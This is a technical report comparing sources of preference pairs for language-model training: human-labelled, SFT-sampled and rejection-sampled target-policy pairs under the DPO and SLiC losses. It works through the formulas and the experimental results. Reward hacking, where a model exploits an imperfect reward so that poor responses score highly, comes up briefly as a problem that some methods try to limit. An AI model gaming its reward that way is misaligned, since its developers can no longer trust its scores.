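# How the source of preference pairs affects preference optimisation: human-labelled, SFT-sampled and reward-model-ranked data compared

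## What is a preference pair, and where can it come from?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of large language models, in which a model learns from comparisons: given one prompt and two responses, which response is better. Two other stages come before it. Developers pre-train the model on a very large body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any passage. They then fine-tune it on example responses of good quality. This step, supervised fine-tuning or SFT, raises the probability that the model gives to each example response, and its product is the SFT policy. ("Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model the action is a whole response, so a policy is just a model seen as a distribution over responses.)

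In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out that a summariser trained only to imitate reference summaries is limited by the quality of those summaries, which often come from web pages. Comparisons are also easier to collect, because people can often say which of two answers is better when they could not easily write a good one.

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, the chosen one (y_w, for "winning") and the rejected one (y_l, for "losing"). People or automated systems can write the responses, and either can pick the winner. Much of the disagreement about preference data comes down to who or what does each task.

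### From comparisons to rewards

Nearly all of this work rests on a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

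A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is two points higher wins 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these win rates. The assumption is a strong one, because it gives all labellers the same reward function and treats their disagreements as noise.

A reward model estimates r, which can't be observed directly. The usual way to build one is to take the SFT policy, add an output layer that returns a single number, and train it on labelled pairs to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Other reward models, called pairwise models, take both responses as input and output A or B to indicate which is preferred. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained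 a pairwise model with 11 billion parameters. On held-out pairs, its choice matched the human label 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for responses from an AI assistant.

### The objective and its solution

With a judge that errs this often, maximising its score without limit is a bad idea. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

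Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method of that name (DPO), give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, say that the real goal is the unconstrained optimum of the true reward, and that the penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes.

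The objective has an exact solution, and the argument is short. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the log-ratio between π and the quantity π_ref · exp(r/β). That quantity does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its total, Z(x), which does not depend on π. What remains is a KL divergence between π and a fixed distribution (plus a constant), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

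$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The target optimal policy is the SFT policy reweighted by exp(reward/β). *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this formula.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and β is 0.5.

| Response | SFT probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Target probability |
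|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 0.66 |

The products sum to Z = 8.28, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Response C, which the SFT policy produced one time in ten, is now the most common. Average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.59, and after the penalty the target policy scores 1.06 on the objective. The unchanged SFT policy would score 0.5. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2 but score only 0.85, because of the penalty for moving so far from the reference.

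Liu and colleagues note that a β near zero puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, while a very large β recovers the SFT policy. With β at 5, the three probabilities in the example would be 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, close to their original values.

Nobody can fill in this table for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and there are far too many. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead repeats a loop in which the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model. DPO and SLiC avoid that loop by training directly on pairs.

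### What the DPO and SLiC losses reward

Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The awkward term, β log Z(x), is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the model under training, π_θ, in the place of π\* gives a loss that contains no reward model and no Z:

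$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss is low when the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. In the example above, suppose C is chosen and A is rejected. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. At the target policy the difference inside the brackets is exactly 2, the gap in rewards, and the loss is 0.13. A wider gap would lower the loss on this pair further, but the gap stays at 2 because widening it would raise the loss on the 12% of comparisons that A wins under Bradley-Terry.

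Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the margin between the two, and Lambert describes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, how DPO can end up lowering the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more.

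SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, reached human preference data slightly before DPO. The version that Zhao and colleagues used is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)$$

The first part is a hinge loss. It falls as the log-likelihood of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one, and once the gap reaches δ it stays at zero and contributes no gradient. The second part lowers the loss when the model keeps probability on a sensible response y_ref, such as the one in the SFT data. It serves roughly the same purpose as the KL penalty but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

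With δ at 1, the hinge for C over A starts at 2.79, because the SFT policy gives A six times the probability of C. The hinge is zero at the target policy. So SLiC compares the current likelihoods, while DPO compares how much they have changed since SFT. However, the name SLiC is not used consistently. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, give a "SLiC loss" with DPO's reference ratios inside the hinge.

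### Who wrote the responses, and who labelled them

Neither formula restricts where y_w and y_l come from, and in theory their source should not matter much. Tajwar and colleagues observe that the methods all have the same optimal policy, but that reaching it would take full data coverage (pairs that cover all the responses that matter) and infinite computation. Real datasets are finite, so practitioners have to choose a source.

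A preference pair has two sources. The response source is the model or person that wrote the two responses. The label source is the human, reward model or AI judge that decided which is better. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use notation that separates the two, with a sampling distribution that supplies the responses and a human rater or preference model that then ranks them. Everyday terms often blur this distinction. "Human preference data" sounds like a description of the labels, but it usually also means that the responses came from a model other than the one being trained.

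The responses and the labels can come from different sources. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) took the prompts and responses of UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from a pool of models, and replaced the labels with those of a preference model called PairRM. PairRM therefore labelled both these pairs and the ones that their own models generated.

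Liu and colleagues compared three sources, and their names for them have stuck:

- Human-labelled pairs, which they call "direct", come from an existing collection that people have judged. The responses come from what they call "mixed unknown policies", which can include the SFT policy, versions of a model at various points in RLHF, and other systems altogether.
- For SFT-sampled pairs ("sft-sample-rank"), the SFT policy writes the responses and a reward model ranks them. Zhao and colleagues had already set this method against direct training on human-labelled pairs.
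- For target-policy pairs ("rso-sample-rank"), the same reward model ranks responses drawn from an estimate of the target optimal policy. Statistical rejection sampling, which keeps or discards each SFT sample with a computed probability, supplies the draws.

On the two axes they sit like this:

| Response source | People choose the winner | A reward model chooses the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | Human-labelled pairs | Public pairs with new labels, as with PairRM |
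| SFT policy | DPO's written recipe | SFT-sampled pairs |
| Estimate of the target optimal policy | Very hard to obtain | Target-policy pairs |

Switching from human-labelled to SFT-sampled pairs changes both the source of the responses and the judge that ranks them, so a difference in results does not by itself show which change caused it. The effect of the responses is much easier to isolate by comparing SFT-sampled with target-policy pairs, because only the responses differ.

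### On-policy and off-policy

Researchers usually borrow terms from reinforcement learning and call responses on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, or off-policy if they come from elsewhere. The policy changes with every training step, however, and authors disagree about how strictly to apply the distinction.

Under the strict definition given by Guo and colleagues, training is on-policy only if the current model wrote both responses. Pairs sampled from the SFT policy are therefore off-policy after the first update. Guo and colleagues distinguish the initial gap between the SFT policy and whatever wrote the dataset from the gradual gap that opens as training changes the model. Sampling from the SFT policy closes only the initial gap, which can be large. When they had GPT-2 Large score responses, it gave clearly lower probability to those from PaLM 2 S than to its own.

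Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, use a looser definition. They count a response as on-policy if it comes from the SFT policy, the model under training, or a policy derived from either, and they acknowledge in a footnote that reinforcement learning usually draws the line elsewhere. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reserves "off-policy" for responses that the model generated before training, and calls those that came with the dataset "offline". Responses sampled from the SFT model before training would therefore be on-policy in *SIMPLEMIX* but off-policy in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*.

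Even a single paper can be inconsistent. A table in Guo and colleagues' paper lists Liu and colleagues' rejection-sampling method as on-policy, although the paper's appendix would rule it out. Liu and colleagues call it an offline method that is closer to on-policy RLHF.

The terms "online" and "offline" are also used inconsistently. Strictly, they describe whether new responses and verdicts arrive during training or the dataset is complete beforehand. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the terms have no unified definition in this field, and that some researchers call even RLHF offline if its reward model is fixed. A later survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), classifies standard offline preference optimisation as off-policy learning and treats the online variants as a bridge to on-policy learning.

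The looser sense of "on-policy" is more useful for comparing sources of pairs, because it depends on where the responses came from, which does not change during training. In the rest of this report, on-policy responses are those generated by the model being trained or by the SFT model it started from, and all others are off-policy. Target-policy pairs therefore count as on-policy, since the SFT policy generates every candidate.

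### What the original DPO paper assumed

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as sampling two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, having people label which one they prefer, and then minimising the DPO loss on those pairs. They add that, in practice, one would rather reuse a public preference dataset than collect a new one. They assume the responses in such datasets were sampled from an SFT policy, and they use that policy as both the starting point and the reference whenever it is available.

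When the policy that wrote the responses is unavailable, fine-tuning a model on the dataset's chosen responses can provide a substitute reference policy. This is meant to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy in the loss and the unknown policy that wrote the data. It moves the reference policy towards the existing data instead of sampling new data from the policy.

Their three experiments built preference pairs in different ways. For positive film reviews, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings from their own SFT model and formed six pairs per opening, judged by a sentiment classifier. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human labels on samples from a different, similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, in which a large, unidentified language model had written the responses. No SFT model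 was available for this task, so they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen responses alone. None of the experiments fully matches the written recipe, because the sentiment task used responses from its own SFT model but no human labels, and the other two used human labels on another model's responses.

Liu and colleagues later wrote that DPO had used human preference data from other policies in all its experiments. This is true of the summary and dialogue experiments but not the sentiment one. They also make a more basic objection to the recipe itself, arguing that pairs used to estimate the target optimal policy should come from that policy, so samples from the SFT policy still have the wrong distribution. In the three-response example, the SFT policy would write C, the answer the target policy is most likely to give, only one time in ten.

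## How can pairs be drawn from a policy that has not been trained yet?

Sampling from the target optimal policy seems to require the model that training is supposed to produce. But the target is only a reweighted SFT policy, and developers have both the SFT policy and a reward model before preference training starts. The method that Liu and colleagues built on this, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), generates many more SFT responses than it needs and discards most of them at random, with probabilities calculated so that the remaining ones resemble draws from the target policy. It works like this:

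1. Train a pairwise reward model on human-labelled pairs.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT policy.
3. Score each response by comparing it with a baseline response.
4. Keep 8 of the 64 by statistical rejection sampling.
5. Form four pairs from the 8, and let the reward model pick the winner of each.
6. Train the policy on these pairs with a DPO or SLiC loss.

The prompts come from the SFT training set, so people label nothing after step 1.

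### Turning a win probability into a score

Rejection sampling needs a number for each response, but a pairwise model only compares two responses. Liu and colleagues give a baseline response y_b a score of zero and run the Bradley-Terry formula backwards:

$$r(x,y) = \mathrm{logit}\big(\rho(x,y,y_b)\big) = \log\frac{\rho(x,y,y_b)}{1-\rho(x,y,y_b)}$$

Here ρ is the reward model's probability that response y beats the baseline y_b. A response with an 88% chance of winning scores 2, one with an even chance scores 0, and one with a 27% chance scores −1.

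The baseline is a random sample from the SFT policy. If the reward model followed Bradley-Terry exactly, changing the baseline would shift every score by the same amount, which wouldn't affect the later steps. Real pairwise models aren't guaranteed to be that consistent, so an unlucky baseline could also distort the gaps between scores. Liu and colleagues mention fitting the scores to all the comparisons among the candidates instead, but left that for future work.

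### Why the unknown normaliser cancels

RSO uses rejection sampling in the statistical sense. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term comes from computational statistics, but in language-model work it usually means scoring a batch of responses, keeping the best ones and fine-tuning on them.

If you want samples from a distribution p but can only draw from another distribution, q, you can choose a number M large enough that M·q(y) is at least p(y) for every y. You then draw y from q and keep it with probability p(y)/(M·q(y)), so samples that q produces too often relative to p are rejected more often.

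In RSO, p is the target policy π\* and q is the SFT policy. From the formula for the target policy, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The smallest M that works is the largest value this ratio takes, exp(r_max/β)/Z(x), where r_max is the highest reward of any response. Dividing the ratio by M gives the acceptance probability:

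$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

The incomputable Z(x) appears in both the ratio and M, so it cancels. The SFT probability of the response also cancels, so the algorithm needs only the reward scores.

To check that the kept responses have the right distribution, take the chance of drawing a particular y and keeping it. That is π_sft(y) times π\*(y)/(M·π_sft(y)), or π\*(y)/M. Summed over all responses this gives 1/M, the overall chance of keeping a draw. Dividing the first by the second leaves π\*(y). The theorem in the paper gives the overall acceptance rate as the average of exp((r − r_max)/β) over SFT samples, and says that the algorithm draws from the target policy as the number of candidates goes to infinity. (Strictly, the target here is the optimal policy for the learned reward model, with all that model's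 mistakes.)

The three-response example from the previous section gives the same result. At β = 0.5, responses A, B and C have acceptance probabilities of 0.02, 0.14 and 1. Multiplying these by their SFT probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and adding the products gives an overall acceptance rate of 0.15, so 85% of draws are rejected. C makes up 66% of the accepted draws, which matches its share under the target policy.

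### Four candidates, worked through

Suppose the SFT policy has written four responses to a prompt, with rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.

| Reward | Distance below the best | Acceptance probability, β = 0.5 | Acceptance probability, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

For each candidate, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the candidate if the number is below the acceptance probability. One pass through the four candidates keeps an average of about 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 3.4 at β = 5.

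If the algorithm still has too few candidates, it sets aside those it has kept, finds the highest reward among the rest and makes another pass. Suppose the first pass at β = 0.5 kept only the candidate with reward 2. The candidate with reward 1.5 is now the best one left, so its acceptance probability rises from 0.37 to 1, and the other two rise to 0.37 and 0.05. Each pass always accepts the best remaining candidate, so the loop can't run forever without adding any.

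### What β does

As β approaches 0, so does the acceptance probability of every candidate except the best. Each pass then keeps only the best remaining response, so eight passes keep the top 8 of the 64. If only one response is kept, this is best-of-N sampling. Liu and colleagues point out that this special case is the "rejection sampling" that Anthropic and Meta (for Llama 2) used in their RLHF work.

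As β grows, every acceptance probability approaches 1, and the algorithm keeps the first eight candidates whatever their scores. These are ordinary SFT samples, so SFT-sampled pairs are also a special case of target-policy pairs. Lowering β moves the sampling from SFT towards best-of-N.

Liu and colleagues recommend a small β if the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one if it isn't. Trusting the top score too much can lower accuracy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose at first as N grew and then fell, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

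To choose β for RSO, Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summaries of Reddit posts, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate against the reference summaries. They held the coefficient inside the loss at 0.05 throughout. (DPO uses a single β for both purposes, but they treat the two as separate settings.)

The judge in this test was the same reward model that had scored the candidates and labelled the pairs. Errors in the reward model therefore can't easily explain the poorer result at β = 0, because a policy that had learned to exploit them would have done well with this judge. Perhaps the eight top-scoring responses are too similar for comparisons between them to teach the policy much, but this test can't confirm that. I would not reuse the value 0.5 with other reward models, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

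### What it costs

For each prompt, RSO needs 64 generated responses and 67 calls to the reward model: 63 to compare responses with the baseline and 4 to label the final pairs. If the reward model ranks SFT-sampled responses in a tournament, each prompt needs 8 responses and 7 comparisons. Training directly on human-labelled pairs needs no generated responses or reward-model calls.

Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time. They sample only once per prompt, while training can go over the same pairs several times. The reward model outputs only one token per comparison, and the work can run in parallel over the whole dataset.

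### Where the samples miss the target

The theorem assumes unlimited candidates, but RSO has 64. This matters most for r_max, which should be the highest reward any response could get. The algorithm uses the highest reward in the pool instead, so if the SFT policy's best response is missing from the pool, the algorithm accepts the other responses too easily.

One could instead use a known upper limit on the reward, as *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes for models that generate their output in a series of steps. The samples are then exact, but the acceptance rate is too low to be practical when the temperature (the counterpart of β) is small. In an example from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the best response beats a typical one by 1 point and β is 0.1, so the acceptance rate is exp(−10), or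 about one in 22,000.

At that rate, a pool of 64 would almost never contain enough acceptable responses. RSO still returns eight, because each pass accepts the best remaining candidate. The output is close to the top 8 of 64, with no indication that the sampling has failed. Xiong and colleagues warn that training on such samples can give worse results than ordinary DPO.

The size of the error is known for a close relative of RSO. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a method that picks one of n candidates with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). Drawing candidates at random from a fixed pool until one passes RSO's acceptance test would select them with the same probabilities. The KL divergence from the target distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the three-response example, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of 0.37 with 8 candidates and 0.05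 with 64. When β is very small, however, nearly all of the target probability is on the best response, and n has to be larger than one divided by the SFT probability of that response.

This result covers only the first pick. RSO draws eight responses without replacement, which flattens the distribution. Each response can fill only one of the eight places, even if the target policy gives it most of the probability, as with C. The published code also stores candidates by their text, so several copies of the same response count as one. With only A, B and C to choose from, a pool of 64 samples would shrink to three. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so duplicates matter mainly when responses are short. The falling bar in later passes, however, affects every prompt, and if RSO kept all 64 candidates, the rewards would have no effect.

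The candidates also come from a slightly different distribution than the SFT policy in the formula. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words likelier still, and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) correct for this kind of mismatch by adding log(π_ref/π_gen) to reward/β before computing the acceptance probability, where π_ref is the reference policy and π_gen is the distribution that the samples came from. RSO's code has no such term, so its samples lean towards responses that were already common.

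Drawing more candidates would reduce some of these errors, but rejection sampling can only select from the responses that the SFT policy produces. A response that the policy gives one time in a hundred has a 47% chance of appearing among 64 samples. For one in a thousand, the chance is 6%. If the policy never produces a response, no value of β can make it available. Huang and colleagues prove a general limit for methods that sample from a fixed model and score the results. However much computation these methods use, the quality they can guarantee depends on the reward model's error and on how much probability the fixed model gives to good responses.

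### Later uses of the idea

Xiong and colleagues address low acceptance rates with multi-step RSO, which approaches the target distribution by starting with a large β and gradually lowering it, so that each distribution is close to the one before. In their example, eleven steps would raise the acceptance rate from one in 22,000 to about 40% per step. A model trained with multi-step RSO scored 2.59 on a separate reward model, compared with 2.25 for one trained with ordinary RSO.

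Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues use the acceptance probabilities when a model is answering questions, without any preference training. They weight each candidate's vote on the final answer to a maths or coding problem by its acceptance probability. The sum of these probabilities estimates how many samples from the target policy the pool contains (1.5 for the four candidates above at β = 0.5), so the system can keep generating until it has enough.

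Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the test to whole pairs in *Ada-RS*. They replace the reward with the gap in reward between the two responses, and keep a pair with probability exp((gap − largest gap)/β). They then use the pairs they kept in DPO to teach a shopping assistant when to skip its written reasoning. But this rule favours pairs with wide gaps, so the responses it keeps are no longer samples from the target policy.

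*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) applies rejection sampling after training, to filter the outputs of a model optimised against an imperfect reward. The aim is to limit reward hacking, where poor responses get high scores. If filtering would take too many attempts per accepted sample, the paper offers fine-tuning on an adjusted reward instead.

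## What happened when the three sources were compared directly?

Liu and colleagues tested RSO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as an AI assistant. The model trained on target-policy pairs ranked first on both tasks with every evaluator. However, the size of its advantage depended heavily on the task, and other parts of the training changed along with the source of the pairs.

### The two datasets

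The summarisation data comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Most researchers call it TL;DR, after the Reddit abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". The OpenAI team started with about three million posts that included a short summary by the poster, and kept 123,169 of them, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries for the same post, some written by the posters and others by several generations of OpenAI's summarisation models. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

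The assistant data is Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" collection, or HH, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. Liu and colleagues used only this helpfulness part and left out the conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies. Bai and colleagues collected the helpfulness comparisons in three batches:

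- 44,000 came from an early model that had been trained to imitate its own behaviour under a helpful, honest and harmless prompt.
- 52,000 came from best-of-N sampling, usually with N at 16.
- 22,000 came from a series of models trained with RLHF.

The HH labels are noisier than those in TL;DR. Bai and colleagues selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by the quality of their choices. They later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

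### How the experiment worked

The policy was T5-large (770 million parameters), and the reward model was the 11-billion-parameter version of T5. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on example responses. For TL;DR, these were 117,000 summaries written by the posts' authors. HH has no separate set of examples, so they used the chosen reply from each preference pair.

They then trained the policy on each of the three kinds of pairs with each of three losses, for a total of nine models per task. The results below are for the DPO loss, and the automatic evaluators ranked the sources in the same order under the two hinge losses. They trained directly on the human-labelled pairs. They built the SFT-sampled pairs from eight responses per prompt, the same number that RSO keeps after rejection sampling.

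Three automatic evaluators compared each trained model's responses with a reference response to the same prompt:

- The proxy reward model is the same 11-billion-parameter model that labelled the sampled pairs.
- The gold reward model is a version of Google's PaLM 2 that Liu and colleagues trained on the same human comparisons.
- The PaLM 2 judge is a larger version with no such training. It works from a prompt containing a few worked examples and judges each comparison eight times, with the order of the responses swapped in half of them.

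Win rates on the two tasks are hard to compare because they are measured against different reference responses. A model wins on TL;DR by beating a summary that a Reddit user wrote quickly for their own post, while on HH it has to beat the better of two replies from a much larger model. A 40% win rate on HH may well be more impressive than 70% on TL;DR.

### What the automatic evaluators found

Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against the reference response.

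| Task | Evaluator | Human-labelled | SFT-sampled | Target-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Proxy reward model | 84.4 | 88.6 | 92.4 |
| TL;DR | Gold reward model | 76.1 | 78.1 | 82.2 |
| TL;DR | PaLM 2 judge | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| HH | Proxy reward model | 51.6 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| HH | Gold reward model | 36.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| HH | PaLM 2 judge | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |

On HH, nearly all of the improvement came from replacing human-labelled pairs with SFT-sampled ones. This switch added 15.6 points under the PaLM 2 judge, and target-policy sampling added only 1.4 more. Under the gold reward model, the gains were 22.5 and 0.5 points. On TL;DR, both gains were small, and the second was larger (1.3 and 2.8 points under the PaLM 2 judge).

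Differences of about one point don't mean much here. Liu and colleagues report a judge's score of 69.0 for the SFT-sampled TL;DR model, but 68.5 in a separate comparison of sampling methods. The proxy score is identical to two decimal places in both, so the half-point difference presumably comes from evaluating the same model twice.

Several factors could explain why the human-labelled pairs did so much worse on HH, but the experiment did not vary them separately. The responses in these pairs came from models almost 70 times the size of the policy, and many were the best of 16 attempts. The HH labels are also noisier than those for TL;DR. Before DPO started, the policy had already learned to imitate the chosen response in every pair, so only the rejected responses were new to it.

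Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that fine-tune the model on its own best responses and never use a rejected one. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) trains on the highest-scoring response in each batch. ReST (reinforced self-training) trains on every response whose score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is above 0.7. The PaLM 2 judge gave RAFT 53.8% on TL;DR and 25.0% on HH, and ReST 34.4% and 15.6%. (ReST is designed to run for several rounds, and Liu and colleagues ran only one.)

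RAFT used the same SFT policy and reward model as the SFT-sampled pairs, but scored about 15 points lower on both tasks than training on those pairs. So the benefit of SFT-sampled pairs can't come only from showing the model its own good responses. On HH, RAFT did slightly better than DPO on human-labelled pairs. The results don't include a score for the SFT policy, so it is hard to tell how much DPO on the human-labelled pairs improved the model, if at all.

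In one published example, a user asks for the fastest way to post a letter. The model trained with DPO on human-labelled pairs lists steps, four of which are to ask the post office for a tracking number. The model trained on target-policy pairs suggests First Class or Express mail. Liu and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method, but it does show how limited a 770-million-parameter assistant was.

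### A larger policy and a new domain

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 11-billion-parameter policy. On HH, the PaLM 2 judge gave win rates of 52.8% for human-labelled pairs, 66.8% for SFT-sampled pairs and 70.3% for target-policy pairs. The large gain from replacing human-labelled pairs therefore persisted in a policy 14 times larger, and the further gain from sampling from the target policy instead of the SFT policy grew to 3.5 points. On TL;DR the three sources were almost level, at 85.0%, 85.7% and 86.0%. Liu and colleagues report the overall improvement in relative terms, as 1.1% on TL;DR and 33.1% on HH, which is 1.0 and 17.5 percentage points.

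Another test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The SFT policy had learned to summarise only Reddit posts, and all the human comparisons were of Reddit summaries. A reward model can score responses to any prompt, so the sampled pairs, unlike the human-labelled ones, could use news articles. The judge's win rates still differed little, at 37.4%, 38.6% and 39.7% in the same order as before, although using news articles should have been a considerable advantage. Measured by the proxy reward model, the gain was again larger, from 61.3% for human-labelled pairs to 69.4% for target-policy pairs.

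### What human raters preferred

In the human evaluation, three Amazon Mechanical Turk raters judged each set of three responses to a prompt, one from each DPO-trained model. The responses appeared in random order without model names. Each rater scored every response from 1 to 5 and chose the best, and the majority choice counted.

| Task | Measure | Human-labelled | SFT-sampled | Target-policy |
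|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Chosen as best | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| TL;DR | Average quality | 3.84 | 3.74 | 4.02 |
| HH | Chosen as best | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| HH | Average quality | 3.04 | 3.21 | 3.37 |

(The percentages don't add up to 100 because some sets had no winner.)

Target-policy pairs came first on both tasks. On HH, the raters ranked the three sources in the same order as the automatic evaluators had. On TL;DR, the raters ranked SFT-sampled pairs last, although all three automatic evaluators had ranked them second, and Liu and colleagues don't comment on the difference. The raters also ranked SFT-sampled pairs last with a hinge loss, choosing the model trained on them 11% of the time and the one trained on human-labelled pairs 21%.

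The SFT-sampled model may have come last partly because raters picked the best of three summaries. If its summaries were similar to the target-policy model's but usually slightly worse, they would rarely be picked, even if most raters preferred them to the human-labelled model's. But this can't explain why the SFT-sampled model also had the lowest quality scores, because raters scored each summary separately.

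The difference could also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report that 47 raters completed a median of 16 tasks each. If the average was close to the median, they made about 750 judgements. With three raters per set and four comparisons (two datasets and two losses), that is about 60 prompts per comparison. On that estimate, 21% against 10% is 13 summaries against 6. The real number of prompts may be higher, since a few crowdworkers often do most of the work, which pulls the average above the median. In Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 people initially produced 80% of the data.

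A third possibility is that training with the reward model led the policy to produce something that people don't value in a summary. The proxy and gold reward models would tend to miss this, because they were trained on the same comparisons. The PaLM 2 judge was not trained on them, but its results for these two models differed by only about one point, so the human ratings conflict with it only slightly. On TL;DR, then, this experiment provides little evidence that SFT-sampled pairs are better than human-labelled ones, but stronger evidence that target-policy pairs are better than both.

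### What else changed with the source

The 15.6-point gain on HH combines the effects of new responses and new labels. Liu and colleagues could have separated the two by using the reward model to relabel the responses in the human-labelled set, but they did not try this.

On TL;DR, the prompts also differed. The human-labelled pairs use the posts that OpenAI's labellers saw, while the sampled pairs use the posts in the SFT training set. This shouldn't matter on HH, where the prompts were the same because the SFT examples came from the preference pairs.

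The sampled sources also provided more pairs. Each prompt gave four, so the 117,000 TL;DR posts could produce about 470,000 pairs, compared with the 93,000 human comparisons that Liu and colleagues report using. On HH the ratio was about four to one. More pairs may help, but a test on TL;DR suggests that going beyond four per prompt doesn't help much. Liu and colleagues varied how many responses they sampled and how they ranked them. In some runs they held a tournament, in which the winners of each round were paired again until one response was left.

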